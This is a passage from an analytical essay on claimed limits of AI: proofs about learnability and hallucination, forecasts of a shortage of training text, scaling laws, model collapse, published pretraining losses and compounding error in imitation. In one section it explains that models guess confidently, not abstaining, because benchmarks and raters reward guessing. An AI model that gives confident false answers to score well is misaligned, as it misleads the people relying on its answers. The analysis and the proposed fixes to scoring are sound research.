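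Van Rooij and colleagues restrict D to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, and Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. But it excludes very little. A computer can efficiently sample gibberish, for example, and the outputs of functions designed to be impossible to reverse. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the objection.

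### The length of the program

Hirahara's result also depends on a cap on the program's length, which Guerzhoy does not discuss. Even in the hard cases, Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. According to Hirahara, the hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program can express the same rule.

Writing out such a rule takes only about n bits, so in the hard cases the whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real models are much larger than that. If a situation is a million characters of text, n is about 8 million, whereas a model with 340 billion parameters takes up about 5.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter.

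Van Rooij and colleagues treat K as the engineer's memory and note that buying more memory increases K. But when Hirahara wrote, nobody had proved that learning stays NP-hard without a tight cap, and he describes strong obstacles to such a proof. One can drop the cap by assuming that certain codes are unbreakable, a stronger conjecture than NP ⊄ BPP. This would fix the problem with K but leave the problem with D.

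### Could a better proof work?

Guerzhoy argues that a correct proof would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, and nobody knows how to do that. Optimists face the same difficulty. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that it is human-level. He does not claim that human behaviour is easy to learn.

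A weaker version of the proof might show that no machine can learn some part of human behaviour. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption. If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key as long as the message, no learner can predict the result from training data that leave out the key. Guerzhoy considers this failure uninteresting, because the data leave out exactly what the learner needs. When people carry out a procedure that complicated, somebody has usually written it down or programmed it, so training data can include the instructions as well as the results.

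His argument from evolution, that a physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language, is also meant to apply to claims about learning, but it has less force here. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a computation and allow that an efficient program for it exists. They deny only that anyone can feasibly find that program from records of behaviour, which evolution did not use.

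Children are a closer comparison. A child learns to talk like the people nearby within a few years, mostly from examples, but starts with a brain already shaped by evolution. In learning theory terms, the child has an excellent inductive bias. The theorem gives no reason to think engineers cannot find a good one too, because it does not use any structure in human behaviour.

Language models also provide a test of van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. Predicting the next token of a human text is a fair example of the task, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the behaviour. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from and ten of them would be natural, a random choice would be natural one time in 10,000, and language models do far better than that.

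Defenders of an intractability theorem usually point out that it applies only as n grows without limit, so success at one size does not contradict it. But this also means that the theorem cannot support a forecast about the next few decades, because it does not give the value of n at which the difficulty begins.

### Diagonalization and the duty to answer

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory of computation to argue that language models will always state some falsehoods. The argument's main step is diagonalization, as in Turing's proof about the halting problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument and adds others.

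Every model is a program, so you can list all possible models, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and you can number all possible questions the same way. If the "true" answer to question i is defined as something other than what hᵢ answers, every model is wrong about at least one question. Neither more training nor a second model that checks the first can change this, because the improved system is already on the list.

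Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model is wrong infinitely often, but their proof contains a small error. It matches question k with model number k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model comes up only once. The theorem is still true, because the proof works if you match the questions with models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that each model comes up infinitely often.

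Guerzhoy found the more serious weakness, in the proof about human behaviour. The theorem constructs a set of answers specifically so that every model fails on it. It gives no information about the actual answers to questions about medicine or history.

The halting problem is a better example because its questions have factual answers. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that has to answer yes or no to every question of the form "will this program stop?" must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, you could store the corrections in a table, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem.

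Both arguments assume that the model always answers. In the halting theorem, the only permitted outputs are yes and no. In the diagonal argument, any output that differs from the true answer counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If a model may decline to answer, it can avoid all false statements about halting by answering only when it has a proof, much like Microsoft's checker for device drivers.

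In their discussion of the halting problem, Mohsin and colleagues distinguish refusing to answer, which "reveals incompleteness", from attempting an answer, which leads to hallucination. For a doctor or a lawyer, an incomplete answer and a false one are very different faults. The limit on hallucination is therefore conditional. Its weak premise is that the model must attempt an answer, which is a choice about how it should respond.

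### Facts that follow no pattern

Mohsin and colleagues also argue from the number of examples. Some facts, such as the birthdays of strangers, follow no pattern, so a learner has to see each one. This is true, but their formula exaggerates the cost. For m random yes-or-no facts, they state that a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

(m/ε²) × log(m/δ)

where ε is the permitted error rate and δ the permitted chance of failure. They derive this from a theorem about how many examples are *enough*, which cannot show how many are *necessary*.

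A learner that memorises its examples can need fewer of them than the formula gives. If the examples are accurate and every fact is equally likely to come up, about 18 million random examples give it a 99% chance of seeing all of a million facts. Once it has seen them all, its error rate is zero. The formula, however, grows without limit as ε shrinks, and at ε = 1% it already gives 180 billion examples, ignoring its unknown constant.

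Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala found a more informative limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They start from an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of these facts appear only once. If you remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text does not contain that fact. The next statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of giving a fact that the text lacks.

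Pretraining teaches a model to produce statements about as often as they occur in real text. Kalai and Vempala call a model that does this *calibrated*. About 20% of the birthdays that a calibrated model produces must be ones that were not in its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and only one date in 365 is right for each person. Nearly all of these birthdays are therefore wrong, so about a fifth of all the birthdays the model produces are wrong.

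The limit applies to isolated facts. Kalai and Vempala found no similar reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times in its training data, or about arithmetic, where a rule gives the answer. Test results show a similar division. Mohsin and colleagues report that GPT-4's statements about people with rarely visited Wikipedia pages were less than 40% accurate, compared with over 90% for very popular subjects.

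This result doesn't need an invented set of true answers, so it is much closer to practice than the diagonal argument. But calibration is again a premise that developers' models don't have to meet. A model that repeated only the birthdays it had seen would be badly calibrated in this sense, but it would invent no birthdays. Kalai and Vempala say that training after pretraining may reduce hallucination in this way, while making the model less calibrated.

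### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues examine why models still guess after extensive further training when they could avoid hallucination by declining to answer. They first show that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It needs only a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pretraining.

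They attribute the guessing to tests that reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining. Mohsin and colleagues list eight widely used tests that score this way, including GPQA for science and SWE-bench for programming. A ninth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its guidelines an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with small errors. People who rate answers for training also tend to prefer confident ones.

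Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.6 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 and should abstain.

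### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in this way. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share the model answered wrongly instead of declining. In autumn 2026, the firm's rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

All these models are programs, so the theorems of Xu and colleagues apply to all of them equally. The wide gap between the models must therefore come from how the companies built and trained them.

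A low rate can still come with many false answers. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and guesses on 60% of the rest, while another gets 40 right and guesses on only 10% of the rest. Each gives six wrong answers. A model could also bring its rate to zero by never answering, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of correct answers.

### What a model that can abstain still cannot do

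The halting theorem also limits a model that can decline to answer. If such a model never makes a false statement about halting, it must decline to answer about infinitely many programs. If it declined for only finitely many, storing the missing answers in a table would solve the halting problem. The theorem does not show how many of those programs anyone would want to ask about.

A model that has never seen an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday, must abstain, guess or look it up. Looking it up avoids the limit on learning from the training text, provided that someone has recorded the date correctly in a place the model can search.

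Abstaining well also requires a model to judge accurately how likely it is to be right, which current training does not reliably teach. Mohsin and colleagues report that when models are 90% confident, they are right much less than 90% of the time, especially about rare subjects. Even a model that judged its chances perfectly would make some mistakes under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. With the confidence threshold t at 75%, it should answer whenever it is 80% sure, and one in five of those answers would be wrong. Raising t to 99% would remove most of these errors, but the model would withhold many correct answers.

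## The supply of human-written text

The theorems of learning theory do not specify how much text a real language model needs. Developers found by experiment that models predict text better when they train on more of it, so they kept making their training sets larger. Nearly all of that text came from what people had written on the public web, and researchers began to ask when the supply would run out.

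The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They expect the largest training sets to match the usable stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032.

### Counting the text on the web

The estimate of the stock takes four steps:

1. Google's search index covers about 250 billion web pages, though the true number could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.
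2. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. That makes 250 billion × 7,000 / 4, or about 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put in a range for each number instead of a single value, and the median of their simulations was 510 trillion.
3. Much of this text is repetitive or badly written. Experiments with filtered web pages suggested that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it. A fifth would be about 100 trillion tokens.
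4. A model can read the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues treated this as multiplying the stock by three to five, which brings it to about 400 trillion.

Epoch AI, where Villalobos and Ho worked, rounds the result to 300 trillion tokens in its summary, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A separate estimate, based on the number of internet users and what they post, gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web before any filtering, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

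Demand for text has grown much faster than the stock. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, while the stock probably grows by less than 10% a year. The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. If their growth continues at the same rate, the largest will hold about 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and 332 trillion in 2028.

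A second projection starts from computation. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected training runs of that size in 2028 as well. That amount of computation is, by coincidence, close to the 2 × 10^28 FLOP at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect chips to start sitting idle.

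Demand grows so quickly that even if the stock were ten times larger than estimated, it would last only about two and a half years longer. When the text runs out depends more on how companies choose to train. Many of them exceed the recommended ratio of text to model size, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculates that the stock lasts until 2027 if companies exceed the ratio by a factor of five, and that it would have run out in 2025 if they had exceeded it by a factor of 100. Meta's Llama 3 exceeded it by a factor of about ten.

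The first version of the forecast, which the same group made in 2022, wrongly predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. The group estimated the stock of such text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that a good training set needed roughly equal parts of web pages and curated sources like books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better than the curated sources, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Other experiments showed that models could be trained on the same text more than once, which made the effective stock two to five times larger again. The lithography forecasts that Henderson studied went wrong in a similar way.

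Published figures for training set size have stayed fairly close to the trend. According to Alibaba's technical report, Qwen3, a model from April 2025, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, compared with the 24 trillion the trend predicted. The leading American companies rarely publish such figures.

### What the forecast takes for granted

Villalobos and colleagues state most of their premises openly:

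- The stock consists only of public text that people wrote.
- Repetition makes the stock at most five times larger.
- Training sets keep growing as they did before 2024.
- Synthetic text, which language models write, adds little outside fields like mathematics and programming.
- Models do not learn to get much more out of each token.

All of these concern supply, trends or methods, so the limit is conditional. The forecast is also about the size of training sets, while people care about what the models can do. Epoch AI expected companies to find ways around a shortage, partly because they were spending far less on data than on chips and could easily spend more. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would stall scaling at about 10%.

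The first premise leaves out images, video and private messages, which are all large sources of data. Epoch AI counts an image or a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, which puts the web's images at about 300 trillion tokens and its video at about 1,350 trillion. Nobody knows how much learning from video would help a model with text. Private messages belong to competing companies, and using them would raise serious legal problems.

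### What a fixed stock costs

A formula from 2022 makes it possible to estimate how much a shortage of text would matter. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they described the results with a *scaling law*:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited text.

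Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues checked this formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered the data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper and found that the published constants did not fit them well. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, a = 0.3478, B = 2,085.4 and b = 0.3658. For 15 trillion tokens, about the amount Llama 3 was trained on, the third term is 2,085.4 / (1.5 × 10^13)^0.3658, or 0.032.

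| Training text | Extra loss, corrected constants | Extra loss, original constants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 |

With the corrected constants, going from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.021, about 1% of the total. Unlimited further text would lower it by only another 0.011.

That drop is small relative to the total loss because most of the loss is E, which no model can remove. A model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a loss about 0.067 above E. With 15 trillion parameters and 300 trillion tokens, the gap is about 0.023. The increase in scale therefore removes about two thirds of the avoidable loss, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities might come with it.

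Companies that run out of text can still build larger models. In the formula, an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens has only the 0.011 of reducible loss due to limited text. To reach the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter, a company would need about nine times as much text and about 80 times as much computation as a 300-trillion-token run at the same ratio. Epoch AI did a similar calculation with the original constants and found that enlarging the model could provide the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling before progress levelled off.

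These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the law. Hoffmann's team derived it from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a six-hundredth of the estimated stock. With the original constants, fitted to the same experiments, the loss added by a fixed stock of text is three times higher. The law also describes one kind of model trained on each text once, so a different training method could have different constants.

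### Reading the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) reports about 400 training runs that tested the effect of repeating training data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

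Further repetition helps less and less. Their formula for the value of U tokens that a model rereads R times after the first reading is

U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

The table applies this formula to the 100 trillion usable tokens from step 3.

| Total readings | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion tokens |
| 4 | 370 trillion |
| 16 | 1,060 trillion |
| 40 | 1,520 trillion |
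| Unlimited | 1,640 trillion |

The forecast caps the gain from rereading text at a factor of five, which corresponds to fewer than six readings. Villalobos and colleagues knew that the formula allowed a factor of about 15, but they rejected it because the later readings use a lot of computation for little benefit. Companies might find those readings worthwhile once chips are easier to get than text.

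A model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorise it, and its predictions for new text get worse. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford looked for ways to prevent this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation.

Repeating the text and enlarging the model helped at first but then made the results worse. The first remedy was stronger *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value was about 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving. The second remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions. With both remedies, the loss approached a level that the ordinary method would need about five times as much text to reach.

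Running many models at once would be expensive for users, but the team trained a single model to copy the group's predictions. This model was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

This shows that the point where progress levels off depends on the training method. But the experiment used only 200 million tokens, a 500,000th of the usable text on the web, and the prediction that the gain persists at larger sizes is another extrapolation. If the gain held for the full stock, 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 1,500 trillion. At the old rate of growth, demand would reach that level in less than two more years.

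### Text that models wrote

Language models can write far more text than people do, but models trained on that text might copy earlier models' mistakes. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this *model collapse*. Rare things disappear first, because each model produces them slightly less often than they appear in its training data, so the next model has fewer examples to learn from.

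In another version, they kept a tenth of the original articles in every generation, and the models got only slightly worse.

A simple example shows why keeping the original data matters so much. Suppose you measure 49 people from a population whose heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. Their average will typically be off by 7/√49, or 1 centimetre. If you then generate 49 artificial heights around that average, discard the real ones, and calculate the average again, the second estimate has the first error plus a new one of about the same size. After ten rounds the typical error is √10, or about 3.2 centimetres, and it keeps growing with each round.

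If you keep all the earlier heights instead, the new batch in round n makes up only 1/n of the collection. It therefore adds only 1/n of a new error. Independent errors add up as squares, so after many rounds the squared error is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, and the typical error never exceeds 1.3 centimetres.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved both results for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to noisy data, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They also trained small language models on children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but not when the new stories were added to a growing collection that still contained the originals.

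The collapse that Shumailov's group described therefore happens only if developers discard their human-written text, which they have no reason to do. But artificial data can be harmless without being helpful. In the example with heights, the best estimate is still the first one, from the 49 real people, because the artificial heights add no information about the population.

Synthetic text can help only if it adds something the training text lacked or presents existing material in a form that is easier to learn from. Developers can do this by checking the synthetic text or by rewriting good sources. A computer can run a generated program or verify a calculation and discard the failures, which may be why Epoch AI found reliable gains mainly in mathematics and programming.

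Microsoft used GPT-4o to write 50 types of synthetic dataset for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, starting from a varied collection of human-written material. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* notes that Phi-4 matched GPT-4o on some difficult tests, and takes this as a sign that the "data wall" is flimsy. The case is less clear, because GPT-4o, a larger model, had already learned from a great deal of human text and passed some of it on. The result shows that synthetic text can replace a lot of human text for a small model, but not that the strongest model could improve in the same way.

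Not every developer wants synthetic text in pretraining. Microsoft AI (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model pretrained without any. Its developers also tried to remove AI-written material from the pages they collected. Another team at Microsoft built a model largely on synthetic text.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

For several years, outsiders could only guess whether the leading companies were running short of text. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was much larger than its predecessors, but it disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that headlines had been announcing the end of scaling for months before its release.

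On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains why the company published information that helps its competitors. He wants AI companies to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety standards.

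overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the token that actually came next.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
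| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The same drop of 0.12 would have taken over five years at the old rate.

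Under the scaling law, if a company's models and training sets grow by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss should shrink by the same share each year, so the yearly fall should get smaller. A faster fall requires an unusually large increase in resources, better methods or a change in what the test measures.

The chart shows steady improvement in pretraining only from GPT-5.3 onward. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes it as confirmation that pretraining never stopped improving, which is true of 2026 but doesn't fit the years before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that people found disappointing even though its loss was about as low as that of the much later GPT-5.5.

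### Catching up, or speeding up?

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, offers a simple explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it completed a new model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied all the ordinary improvements that had accumulated in the meantime, and then used chips it previously couldn't use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

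The explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026. It also means that the figure of seven times partly reflects how badly the previous years went. A catch-up of this kind ends when the backlog is used up, so these data don't justify projecting the new rate far into the future.

Anthropic's losses give some further evidence. Kaplan published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to OpenAI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR then said that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR also said that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was rather flat. If OpenAI was catching up, its break should be sharper. But OpenAI's past failures cannot explain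 why Anthropic also sped up, so there may also be some real acceleration. METR now gives a range of four to ten times for OpenAI, depending on how the trend is fitted.

The break could also come partly from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose the old method divides a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, for a total of 900. If the new method divides the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.00. Without a correction, this change would have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4 and made the later break look too sharp.

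Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, so a test on code favours them. Ivanov examined this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 models with public parameters. Their losses on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other texts were strongly correlated, and his results hardly depended on which loss he used. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models may differ from the public ones.

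### What the losses do not reveal about text

OpenAI's record is evidence against the view that a shortage of text had already stopped pretraining from improving. It does not show whether a shortage was slowing improvement, because OpenAI did not publish how much text each model was trained on or where the text came from. The fall in 2026 could have come from more web pages, licensed or private sources, repeated text, synthetic text, larger models or better training methods. The cause matters for the forecast, because using ten times as much human-written text would have moved OpenAI quickly towards the limit, while using the same amount more effectively would have moved the limit further off.

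Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. The number of unique human-written tokens would be a more useful axis for studying supply, but no leading company has published that number.

The test sample also differs from the stock in the forecast, because it was code and Villalobos and colleagues counted all kinds of public web text. Code follows strict rules, and it is one of the easier kinds of text to produce synthetically because a computer can check it.

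Loss is also only loosely related to what people want from a model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4o has 127 points and o3 has 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's losses show a break in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index does. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the many tokens they write before answering, and that these tests reward this ability as well as the one loss measures. They have not yet thoroughly tested this possible explanation.

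Ivanov estimated how much progress does not depend on pretraining loss. Among his 19 models, which appeared between January 2025 and July 2026, those with the same loss gained about 6.9 ECI points a year. The best public models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov wanted to know what would happen if companies agreed to cap loss, as Pachocki proposes, and concluded that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A shortage of text that stopped the loss from falling would have much the same effect. He warns that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap left them with no other way to improve.

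## Learning by imitating people

People wrote nearly all existing text, and a common argument concludes that models trained on it cannot do better than people. Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, in which a system learns to reproduce the actions demonstrators took in given situations. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The argument often mixes up two claims. One is that an imitator's small mistakes pile up, so it fails at long tasks that its teachers can finish. The other is that an imitator can at best equal its teachers, even on a short task.

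### How small mistakes add up

Worries about piled-up mistakes, or *compounding error*, are older than today's language models. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for a learner that studies recordings of an expert and then acts alone. Suppose a task has T steps, each step can go well or badly, and all the expert's steps go well. The derivation is short:

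1. In situations that the expert meets, the learner picks a different action with probability e.
2. Until its first mistake, the learner stays in situations of that kind. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most e, and the chance of any mistake in T steps is at most eT.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be in a situation that no recording covers. In the worst case, every step from then on goes badly, which is at most T steps.
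4. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

If e is 0.1%, the bound is 10 bad steps for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step task. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average number of bad steps would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Some tasks are this unforgiving. A driver who has a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and can never get back, spends an average of 4.9 out of 100 steps off the road. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the average to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

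In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied a simpler argument to language models. Suppose each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, and no later token can correct the error. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. To have at least an even chance of producing a correct answer of 100,000 tokens, a model would need an error rate below about 7 in a million. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this problem without a major redesign.

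The two arguments have different premises.

| Premise | Ross and Bagnell's eT² | LeCun's (1 − e)^n |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are permanent | In the worst case | Always |
| Mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step | Not needed | Needed |
| The learner gets no feedback | No advice from the expert on the learner's own attempts | No correction while it writes the answer |

The most important factor is whether errors are permanent. Suppose a model makes an error with probability 1% at each step, but has a 20% chance at each later step of noticing and repairing it. In the long run, its work contains an unrepaired error about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or 5%, of the time. An answer of 1,000 steps is then right about 95% of the time, and so is an answer of 100,000 steps. Without repairs, the 1,000-step answer would be right only 0.004% of the time.

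Models trained to write out their working recheck earlier steps, and a programming agent gets an error message when its code fails. But noticing a mistake is not always enough to fix it, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten but has a 10% chance of error at each step of the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step. The formula gives it a 0.7% chance of completing 500 steps without an error, but it would complete about 90% of 500-step tasks without one.

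### Asking the expert again

In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method called DAgger, which drops the premise that the learner gets no feedback. The learner attempts the task, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these corrections to its training data, trains again and makes another attempt. It therefore trains on the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

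With DAgger the bound becomes roughly ueT, where u is the largest number of bad steps a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over right after it. If that number is three, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps gives a bound of 0.3 bad steps instead of 10. For the driver who can never get back on the road, u is as large as T, and the bound is eT² again.

The method needs an expert willing to keep answering questions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a learner can often do as well from recordings alone, if it trains to maximize the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Language models already train this way, whereas the older analysis measured error by counting wrong actions.

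For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that the learner's expected shortfall is at most

8R × ln(2M/δ)/n

R is the largest possible total reward, M is the number of strategies the learner chooses from, n is the number of recordings, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear in the bound. For example, with a million strategies, 10,000 recordings and a task that either succeeds or fails, so that R is 1, the learner's success rate is at most 1.5 percentage points below the expert's with 99% confidence, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. The older bound has an extra factor of T, so it would guarantee nothing for a task of 1,000 steps.

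The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Let d be the chance that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during a run. d is the same whichever of them is acting, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. The shortfall is at most R × d, and training on the logarithmic loss lowers d directly. Roughly, a mistake that could happen at any of 1,000 steps also has 1,000 chances to show up in each recording.

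Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still correct, but Foster and colleagues point out that the resulting limit applied to one way of learning, not to the recordings themselves. Similarly, the proof about close pairs of stars applied only to cameras.

The new result also requires that the expert's strategy be among those the learner can represent, and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. People who write text are not consistent in the way the formula requires. For experts who vary, halving the shortfall can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step also earns its own reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the task's length after all.

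The formula is also very loose for large models. A model with 340 billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that a guarantee of 1% would require about 3 × 10^15 recordings. The experiments give better evidence that the effect is real. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitators fell no further behind the expert on long runs than on short ones. Small language models gave similar but less clear results.

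The main theorem does not cover a learner that cannot match its expert, such as an ordinary person copying a tightrope walker. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) finds that, under certain conditions, practice can prevent such a learner's errors from compounding, and that practising in a wider range of situations helps.

### How long a task models can finish

METR measures this with the *50% time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. AXRP's podcast episode *47* (January 2026) quotes a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

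That figure allows a rough test of LeCun's formula. If failures came at a constant rate per minute of human work, a model with a 50% chance of completing a 290-minute task would have an 80% chance of completing a 93-minute one. METR's estimate for 80% was 27 minutes. On METR's fitted curve, the model fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant rate predicts. Success seems to depend a great deal on what the task involves, as well as on its length.

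The horizon has also grown quickly. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. In LeCun's formula, a horizon ten times as long means the error rate, e, is about a tenth as high, so developers have been able to reduce e. According to the post, growth will probably slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

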